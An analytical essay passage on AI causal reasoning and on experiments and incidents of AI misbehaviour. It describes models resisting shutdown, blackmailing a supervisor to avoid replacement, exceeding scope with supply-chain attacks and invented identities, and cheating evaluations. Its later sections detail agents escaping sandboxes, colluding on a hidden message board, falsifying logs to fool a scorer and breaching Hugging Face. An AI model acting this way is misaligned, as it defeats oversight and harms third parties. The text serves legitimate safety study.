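Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, at 0.50% by the figures revised in April. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffolding and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

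Both September scores are for the same model, Astra, run with different scaffolding. The standard scaffolding carried forward notes that Astra selected, while the adapter also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Limited memory had also lowered the scores of earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. But tripling the best score from March would have raised it only to 1.5%, so most of the progress since then must have come from something else.

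Training on similar games might be one such source. The ARC Prize Foundation suspected that developers had, perhaps unintentionally, trained models on material resembling its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering without being told about it. To make such training less useful, the foundation scores models on private games that differ from the public ones. Practice might still teach a model how to explore games in general, a skill much like the one Lampinen's agents acquired in training, but the model would have to discover each new game's rules.

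A player has to predict what its actions will do to finish an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people. This ability is causal understanding in the sense of premise 1, at least within the game, and it is consistent with the theorem that agents competent at long tasks have learned a world model. ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of games as logical rules and invented a shorthand for them. These notes are close to the explicit, retrievable knowledge that Marcus demands, although they are in the model's working text rather than its weights.

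However, the games make causes easier to identify, because nothing happens until the player acts, so a change on the screen is nearly always an effect of the last action. The games have nothing like zup, which changes blick and glom without the player seeing it. In the repair test, by contrast, the data were noisy, hidden causes distorted the correlations, and each experiment used up part of a small budget. These differences probably explain much of the gap between Astra's 99.9% on the games and its 43% on the repairs. ARC-AGI-3 also does not test counterfactuals, such as whether a level would have been winnable after a different third move.

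### What the networks represent

Researchers can also look inside a network for a model of the world. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without being shown a board. The researchers then trained other small networks to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and their predictions were nearly always right.

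This alone would show only that the activity correlated with the board. So Li and colleagues intervened, altering the activity to represent a disc as the other colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to choose moves. It had built that representation from passive data, although the data recorded moves, which are actions.

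*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested neural networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave legal turns and valid routes, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist and could not be built. When the researchers intervened by forcing detours, the routes often failed, which exposed errors that had not shown up on ordinary journeys.

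A neural network trained on random legal Othello games had a much more coherent model of the board than one trained on championship games. A possible reason is that good players avoid most positions, so their games provide little evidence about what would happen there. Random play is closer to an experiment and reaches more of those positions.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their future positions accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces between bodies, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity and implied different laws for different samples of solar systems. Accurate prediction can therefore rest on special-purpose rules that fail on a new task, as Pearl would expect.

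These networks were small and learned only from moves, turns or positions. They read no explanations and could not run experiments when a prediction failed. A present-day agent can do both, so it can sometimes correct its mistaken beliefs about the world. But it has to notice the mistake first, and by then it may have taken an action that cannot be undone.

### None, patchy or general

Premise 1 is false if it means that current AI systems have no causal understanding. GPT-6 Astra learned the effects of its actions in games it had never seen, and it could not have known those effects from memorised facts.

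If premise 1 means that language models lack general causal understanding, the evidence supports it. The same model failed to repair nearly half of the simulated systems, and almost all of those with two independent causes. A small change in wording could reverse another model's answer. Models also struggle with images. In *CCRV-Bench* (2026), added constraints lowered the average score of 14 models by 12.7 points on identifying a causal relation in an image and by 22.3 points on predicting the result of an intervention.

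Language models' causal reasoning is therefore uneven, but the areas where they do well have grown quickly. Models seem to do best when they can act, see the result at once and try again. Much work on computers is like this, since a command usually produces an immediate output or error message. Training text also contains many explanations of what commands do. None of these tests measured agents' causal understanding of real computer networks, but it is likely to be one of their stronger areas.

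Patchy causal understanding may be enough for a model to form an instrumental goal. A model could share the coffee robot's simple belief that being switched off would stop it from fetching the coffee, and still be unable to work out why a greenhouse is failing.

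## Experiments on whether AI agents stop when told and stay within limits

A model may allow a shutdown even if it knows the shutdown would keep it from finishing a task. To test this, researchers give an agent a task and a stop order or limit that interferes with it, then count how often the agent disobeys. If agents only execute instructions, as the sceptic says, they should hardly ever disobey a clear one.

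### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, began publishing the best-known tests of this kind in 2025. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the most comprehensive of them, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Schlatter's team asked 13 leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. If the model still managed to answer later problems, the researchers counted this as resistance.

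OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the 13 models tested, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

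Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, by contrast, reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared, which may explain the discrepancy.

A model needs very little causal understanding to resist in this test. The message tells it what the command will do, so it only has to work out that it can't answer questions once the machine is off. Like the coffee robot, it might resist even without that belief, if training has rewarded it for getting past obstacles such as missing files and failed commands and it treats the shutdown script as another one.

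### Whether the instructions were clear

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, suspected that the models couldn't tell which instruction took priority. The team built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counted a run as compliant only if the model used the command immediately after the warning, a stricter standard than Palisade's.

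Gemini complied in 7% of runs when the prompt did not mention shutdown in advance, and in 84% when the prompt said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it. In the other 16%, it wrote in its chain of thought that it had to find a way to finish the task or save its progress. The team then stated that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and that the way to allow it was to keep using the command. Gemini then complied every time, even when the team added that it would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. Thorstad notes that the clarified instructions eliminated resistance in all three models the team tested, which were Gemini, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

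The most informative version restored the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A model whose goal was to stay on for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before, but one whose goal was to finish the problems would have had none. Kenton and colleagues use the same method to distinguish the mouse's goal from what merely helps it reach that goal, and here the method indicates that staying on was at most an instrumental goal. The result also fits LeCun's remark that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

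According to Live Science, Palisade's researchers considered a survival motive and unclear instructions, but thought these "can't be the whole explanation". One of them later agreed with Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general motive to survive.

The shutdown tests give little evidence that these models have a goal of survival, but they suggest that a system can resist shutdown without one. The user gave the models the goal of solving the problems, and they interfered with the shutdown script though nobody asked them to. Russell's coffee robot likewise resists being switched off because it has been told to fetch coffee.

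The clarified instructions apparently acted like the coffee robot's penalty c for resisting shutdown, with c at least as large as the value of the whole task. A smaller penalty would have left resistance the better choice, because the warning made shutdown certain if the model used the command (p = 1). Russell's robot would need its designers to write the penalty into its objective, but a few sentences in the prompt were enough for these models.

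However, somebody has to think of those sentences beforehand. In the DeepMind team's own test, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the team's wording. A user who gives a seemingly clear order therefore can't be sure that a model will treat it as one.

Thorstad compares the models that complied to his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An agent like the dog might prefer to carry on in general but prefer to stop once someone has asked. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that an agent will try to prevent its own shutdown if it expects a better result from staying on. One of the theorem's conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button. An agent like the dog could care about the request itself, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

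Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. He denies that this is much evidence about the case that worries people most, in which a system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons:

- The maths task involved no significant harm.
- Schlatter and colleagues made a single study of a single task.
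- Most of the trouble came from Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions removed the resistance in other models.

The first reason seems the strongest, since a model that gets round a script to finish a quiz might behave differently if people's lives were at stake. The second is weaker than it looks, because the DeepMind team found that models often did not comply in its own version of the test. The third holds only in runs where the prompt told the models to comply. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted most of the time.

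### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the study *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. Its researchers gave a model the role of Alex, an agent with access to a fictional company's emails. In the best-known scenario, as Thorstad summarises it, the emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

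The researchers also tested models from other companies, including GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 Beta. Costa (2026) writes in *The Ghost in the Grammar* that Anthropic reported models from every developer committing harmful acts of this kind in at least some cases, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Explicit warnings in the prompt did not reliably prevent these acts.

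Blackmail takes more causal understanding than getting round a script. The model has to combine facts from separate emails and predict how a person will react to something that has not happened yet:

P(shutdown cancelled | do(threaten)) > P(shutdown cancelled | do(nothing))

A model could also have learned this prediction from novels and news reports, which often describe blackmail. In Zečević and colleagues' terms, it might be repeating a familiar causal fact, although it would still have to recognise that the fact applied to this supervisor.

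The DeepMind team's explanation does not easily extend to Anthropic's blackmail experiments. In one variation, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no goal and said that the replacement system had the same priorities as the current one. This left no task to finish and no conflict with the company except the replacement itself, yet most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it. Others doubted the claim about the new system's priorities, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

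The set-up is open to doubt because it resembles the opening of a thriller. The inbox contains a threat, a deadline and a compromising secret about the person making the threat, and a model trained to continue text might continue the story. The researchers also closed off the harmless ways of avoiding replacement, so their results show what models can do under that pressure but provide little evidence of how often such a situation would arise in an ordinary office.

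### The critics and the replies to them

Mariana Lins Costa, a philosopher at the State University of Ceará in Brazil, argues that grammar leads readers to attribute agency to AI models. A sentence such as "the model threatened him" needs a subject, and she argues, following Nietzsche, that readers therefore assume someone did the threatening. She finds no such someone in the model, which generates text piece by piece from conditional probabilities. Engineers called a model with its scaffolding an "agent", and in her view they thereby assumed agency before they claimed to find it in their results.

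She also argues that this way of speaking interferes with the behavior being studied. Anthropic compares a misaligned model to a trusted employee who suddenly works against the company, and it trains Claude to have the character of an ideal person. If developers train a model to write as a person would and then cast it as an employee about to lose his job, we should expect the text to resemble what a person in that position might write.

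This second argument is a causal claim, which researchers could test by running the same scenario without a name, a role or any language that suggests a person, and seeing whether the rate of blackmail falls. The argument from grammar is harder to test but is less of a problem for the findings, because they can be reported without implying that someone acted. For example, when the emails contain a planned shutdown and a secret, the output often contains a threat, and scaffolding connected to a real mail server would send it. The definitions of Kenton and colleagues and the measure of MacDermott and colleagues also describe goal-directed behaviour without assuming that anybody is behind it.

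Costa thinks the main risk comes from the systems' incoherence combined with people's habit of projecting human traits onto them, particularly in armies and companies. For example, an officer who mistakes a model for a loyal subordinate may trust it with too much. She does not conclude that the systems are safe, so her argument supports premise 2 of the sceptical argument but not its conclusion.

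*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on whether AI systems scheme with research on ape language in the 1970s. Researchers at that time taught apes sign language and reported that the animals could form sentences. When one team reviewed its films of a chimpanzee called Nim, it found that many of his signs copied what a trainer had just signed. The paper argues that research on AI scheming has similar faults, such as readily crediting AI systems with human traits, relying on striking anecdotes, and lacking a theory that states what would count as evidence.

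The comparison fits the blackmail story well, since most people know it as an anecdote about one supervisor and one affair, but it fits the shutdown tests less well. Nobody could repeat Nim's childhood with one sentence changed, but the DeepMind team did something close to this with Gemini a thousand times. They found that the wording of the prompt had influenced Gemini much as the trainer's hands had influenced Nim. The episode suggests that the field can correct such errors quickly when researchers share enough detail for others to repeat their tests.

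A Palisade researcher has defended striking single cases as useful existence proofs, while conceding that they don't explain why a model behaves as it does. The defence is reasonable where security is at stake, because even rare failures make a safeguard unreliable, whatever causes them.

Negative results also help correct a reliance on anecdotes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. The models did little better than chance when asked to tell these tests from records of real coding sessions, so it is hard to attribute the lack of sabotage to the models knowing they were being tested.

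### Agents with a live internet connection

In July 2026, Souly and Kirk's employer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, unintentionally produced evidence about agents in partly real surroundings. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents break into them and find a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had connected the agents to the Internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

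AISI found 19 unauthorized actions on the live Internet in 10 of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in one of its 35 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose software anyone can inspect and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

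These figures aren't a reliable estimate of how often a model will do this. AISI says that one agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public view.

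It is also debatable whether the agents disobeyed anyone. The prompt listed the networks to attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but as OpenAI points out, it did not say how the agents could use the Internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid deceiving strangers. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. This resembles the DeepMind team's explanation of the shutdown tests, in which a model tries to finish a task under ambiguous instructions. But AISI says this does not explain everything, because in some runs agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution.

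In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name recalls Wiener's folk tales, but unlike these AI systems, the bottle factory in his example could not have invented a false identity.

The agent's plan depended on predictions that apparent support from several users would make a maintainer more likely to approve the code, and that a harmless-looking history would calm suspicion. The first prediction was wrong, but both were about how an intervention would change someone else's beliefs, which goes well beyond anything in the Morris worm. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. An agent can correctly predict how people will react while believing that they are part of a test.

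### Attacks in a simulation

After the incident, AISI designed an evaluation to look for the same behaviour without putting anyone at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. The evaluation ran entirely in simulation, again with the filters off, and tested whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its test. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install.

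GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then explicitly instructed the models to stay within a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated Internet targets.

Clearer instructions stopped the resistance in DeepMind's shutdown test but did not stop all of the out-of-scope attacks. This may be because the shutdown instruction applied to a single next step, while a scope limit applies to every step of a long task. Another possible reason is that the agents given a scope limit had a much harder problem to solve, and going outside the scope helped.

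Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A well-behaved agent should ask when it is unsure of its limits. But if it suspects that nobody read its question, it has little reason to treat the reply as approval, although a person might also read such a reply as permission.

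The completion rates depend on ability as well as willingness, because only successful attacks count. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but one always succeeded and the other succeeded one time in five, they would score 30% and 6% despite being equally willing. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference between Astra and Sol, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in a range of other unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than Sol.

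OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results may be correct, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target and still seek out another. Neither figure is therefore a general measure of obedience.

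AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its figures. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were not real and behaved differently as a result. This could raise the rate if the model attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt, or lower it if the model held back because it expected evaluators to be watching.

### Conduct and motive

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published a week before the July incident came to light, suggests that neither asking an agent why it broke a rule nor reading its chain of thought is a reliable way to learn the reason. AISI defined cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or that the rules forbid. It used a language model to search records of cyber tests for such actions, and compared the results with examples that people had identified by hand.

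Every model tried to cheat in some tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. These are minimum rates, since the search may have missed cases. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

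When AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about it. In other cases, a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive, and AISI says some models may have misunderstood the rules.

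Experiments can reveal more about a model's motives by changing the situation so that different motives lead to different behavior. The DeepMind team did this by moving the shutdown to the end of the task. Anthropic's version without a goal was meant to do something similar, but it could not distinguish a model that seeks to stay on from one that is only writing out the plot the emails suggest, because both would resort to blackmail.

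To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the model takes the situation to be real. Telling a model that the emails are genuine does not ensure that it treats them as genuine, and AISI's agents may have mistaken real people for fictional ones. A more direct method might be to intervene inside the network, as Li and colleagues did with their Othello model. If researchers could find and alter a large model's representation of whether its surroundings are real, they could see whether the blackmail or the attacks depend on it.

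## The 2026 breaches: what the agents understood and what they got wrong

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes, found one another and broke into Hugging Face. The records of this breach show agents working for several days on a real computer network, which the tests of causal reasoning had not covered. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gave an outside account of how the agents had reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep them under control.

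### From a test to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a flag, a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and switched off its filters on dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the breach used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

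Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the named flaw gave no way of reaching the flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Having a task with no honest solution seems to have pushed agents into looking for another way. The agents did not choose their tasks, so the pattern is unlikely to have arisen merely because those inclined to cheat preferred the hard ones. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part.

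On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks noticed that other agents were downloading software from the same internal service. It left a note there asking for ideas, and later called itself PHASEONE10841. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the note and begun posting their own. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had posted over 70,000 messages and files to this improvised message board.

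The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the answer to any task without attacking anything. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they began looking for ways to deceive it. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day, hundreds of agents began attacking the company, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran their own commands on its servers and copied private data and code. About 700 had taken part by the time Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

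According to Wijk and colleagues, the task instructions required each agent to exploit its target through the named flaw alone and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. LeCun's remark that the agents in the recent incidents did exactly what they were asked to do therefore does not fit this incident, even if the agents were still trying to complete an assigned task. However, their orders became less clear once they reached the board, where other agents gave them assignments. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, so the agents may have taken these assignments for instructions.

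### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove confidential details and allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they note it.

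The investigators' records were nearly complete. They could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent whose transcript they had. But many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They cannot rule out that it lied to them. The attacking agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests.

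The counts of the agents' motives depend on Sol's judgement, so the agents' messages and actions are better evidence. A chain of thought may not reveal why an agent acted, as AISI found when it studied cheating. But if one agent proposes an experiment, another carries it out and a third changes its plans because of the result, we know the agents responded to evidence, whatever else they were thinking.

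### Experiments and theories

PHASEONE10841 asked for help because it had concluded that its task was impossible. The flaw it was supposed to use did produce some output, but the program threw that output away before any other part could use it. In the terms of a causal model, no path led from the flaw to what the agent could observe:

P(agent sees flag | do(trigger flaw)) = P(agent sees flag)

This is the same kind of reasoning as concluding that pushing down a barometer's needle will not bring a storm. The agent reached its conclusion by examining how the program worked. Other agents then tested some of their own ideas. After one suggested a formula for the flags, another extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed that the formula produced it.

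Some agents also correctly distinguished an event from a record of it. They found logs of their own actions that they could edit, but realised that the scorer would probably rely on a different record. One agent noted that the logs were "Not source of truth". A few agents still deleted entries in case it helped.

The scorer was harder to study because it ran only after an agent submitted its answer, which ended the agent's run, so no agent could watch its own scoring. One agent proposed leaving behind a script that would alert the board when something read the flag. The first alerts misled everyone because several agents had triggered their own scripts by opening the flag file, so those alerts were not evidence of the scorer. The agents recognised the mistake and posted corrections. Later scripts did detect the scorer, and one reported the beginning of the exact command that ran it.

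The agent that had proposed the scripts considered a more ambitious version that would have interfered with the scoring. It estimated that this would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil its own result in more than 20%. Minutes before submitting its answer, it deleted the script. The choice has the same form as the coffee robot's, with a benefit of 0.05 and a harm of 0.2.

Other experiments were much riskier for the agent running them. Some agents had built easier versions of their target programs, and the experiment was to crash a target and see whether the system loaded the replacement. If it didn't, the agent that tried this would almost certainly fail its task. Agents with long budgets recruited agents with little time left and had them run these experiments.

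In one early case, a volunteer agent announced that it would try to force its system to reset and then report back. It never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents inferred from its silence that the crash was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test. That evening, another agent noticed that several volunteers in a different experiment had stopped posting, and called the experiment off. Wijk and colleagues later found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before it did so. No other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. The investigators could not confirm that the experiment was the cause, but the agent had good grounds for suspecting it.

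The agents' work on resets is the clearest case of them giving up a theory. From 9 July, some agents' systems crashed and restarted for no obvious reason. The agents wanted to know why, because a reset might also load one of their modified targets. They first suspected the systems were running out of memory, but the theory lost support when other agents reported resets on systems with plenty of free memory.

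The agents began to collect data instead. One agent built a program that posted a signal to the board at regular intervals, so that the signals would stop when a reset happened and show its time. It also designed the program so that rival theories of how the resets worked would predict different records. When a reset came early on 12 July, the record seems to have settled a minor point about the mechanism, though Wijk and colleagues did not have time to confirm this. OpenAI withheld the details.

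A program that only repeats familiar causal facts would not have got this far. The agents could not have read about the cause of these resets, and they chose observations that would help them decide between explanations. They may have learned this method from the many accounts of debugging in their training text, as the agents in Lampinen and colleagues' study learned from records of an expert's experiments. They still had to apply it to a system whose workings they did not know.

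The message board probably made this easier. In the repair tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra did better when it could see its full history of experiments. The board also preserved results after the agent that produced them had stopped running, and let hundreds of agents try different things at once. Wijk and colleagues think the agents did some things together that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone. The breach is therefore weaker evidence of what any single agent can work out.

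### The check that nobody ran

The agents called the scorer "causal" because they thought it would check how they had obtained the flag. They expected a second AI model to read each transcript, find the first place where the flag appeared and decide whether the agent had got it by exploiting the named flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would find that earlier appearance even if the agent later staged a convincing attack.

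This idea involves the third of Pearl's levels. To know whether an attack gave an agent the flag, one has to ask whether the agent would have had the flag without the attack. A poisoned agent would have, just as the prisoner would have died without the first rifleman's shot. The agents did not use these terms, but they understood that a correct answer reached by the wrong route could fail such a test.

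They were wrong about the scorer. They had taken the idea from a paper on ExploitGym, and Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version did not include the check. If so, any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated:

- In the agents' view, P(pass | do(submit calculated flag)) was close to 0.
- In fact, it was close to 1.

This one mistake made many of their later decisions senseless, even by their own standards. Suppose that an agent has a probability v of passing if it submits the calculated flag, and that it can instead run an experiment that ruins its own chances. The experiment has a probability q of helping n other agents to pass that would otherwise have failed. A group that cares only about the number of passes should want the experiment if:

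q × n > v

A poisoned agent thought that v was almost zero, so even a small chance of helping others seemed worth taking. One agent with a very large budget left was reluctant to end its run early, but then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If the calculated flag was enough, however, v was almost 1 and the other agents could already pass, so the volunteers gave up a nearly certain pass for information that nobody needed.

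The mistake was understandable at first, because the agents had read about such a check in the designers' own paper. It lasted because they received almost no feedback. An agent that submitted the calculated flag stopped running, so it could not tell the others whether it had passed. The scripts that agents left behind could show a command running on their own systems, but could not rule out that a model was reading the transcripts somewhere else. The agents hoped that one of these scripts would report a pass or a fail. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which one did, although they could not establish the result of the last attempt.

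By contrast, when an agent ran an ordinary command, it usually saw the result at once. This helps explain how the agents could know so much about the software they were working with and still be wrong about the scorer for days.

The agents' assumptions about the scorer were also inconsistent. They tried to falsify the record of their commands but wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing, and a model with access to the full transcript could have read both. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training may explain this, because OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising models for what they write in their chains of thought. The agents may have learned that scorers ignore the chains of thought. If so, they were relying on something that had been true during training, like the agent that kept going to the coin's usual place.

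### Bad forecasts and vague plans

The agents predicted resets badly. After several on the evening of 9 July, one agent announced that they came at regular intervals and told others to prepare for the next, which did not come when predicted. After two larger waves around midnight on 11 July, another agent assumed the third would come after the same interval and persuaded others to hurry their experiments. That prediction was also wrong. Two waves give only one interval, which cannot show a regular pattern.

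There is also weak circumstantial evidence that the agents caused some of the resets themselves while experimenting with ways to falsify their records. If so, they were looking for a timetable in resets that partly depended on their own actions. PHASEONE10841 made a similar error about the board. It thought that many agents had discovered at the same time how to exchange messages, and did not realise how much its own note had prompted them.

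The agents also sometimes misjudged one another. One agent proposed a risky step and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected. It waited only about 40 seconds and took the silence as consent. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

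The attack on Hugging Face rested on especially weak reasoning. Many agents had no clear account of how it would help them and hoped to find something useful. Some thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer, or even the programs they were supposed to attack. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why they thought this. One of the board's main organisers assigned agents to look for such a connection and asked them to report negative results too. It admitted that there probably wasn't a connection. The agents found nothing, and the organiser seems to have lost interest in the attack.

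Meanwhile, the same agents were accurately predicting how Hugging Face's servers would behave. They found new weaknesses, tested them, and passed on methods that other agents could repeat. To break in, they had to know what their commands would do to the servers, but they did not have to be right about why breaking in was worthwhile.

Better causal understanding might therefore have prevented the breach. If the agents had known how OpenAI scored them, most would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, since they already had the answers they needed. They would still have cheated, but without involving another company. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the danger also came from what the machine did not understand, but these agents understood enough about computers to turn a mistaken belief into a successful attack.

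### What training had already taught them

A sceptic might suspect that the agents were repeating tricks picked up in training, with little understanding of why they worked. OpenAI's report gives this some support. In May, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note on shared infrastructure asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and began to reply. The research model was in training while this earlier message board existed, and OpenAI thinks the training reinforced the habit of looking for improvised ways to communicate.

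Training had also rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by comparing its output with that of a hidden original. It managed to read the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent found that it had more control over the computer than anyone had intended, and used that control to change the time. Both agents got a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

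These findings could explain why the agents looked for other agents and for gaps in their surroundings, much as trial and error could teach the coffee robot to press its button. But training could not have taught them what caused that week's resets or how a particular Hugging Face server would respond. They most likely learned a general approach through reward and filled in the details by investigating. If so, they needed causal understanding to carry out the attack, but not to become inclined to attempt something like it.

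### Why they joined, and whether they knew better

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and classify their reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
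| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

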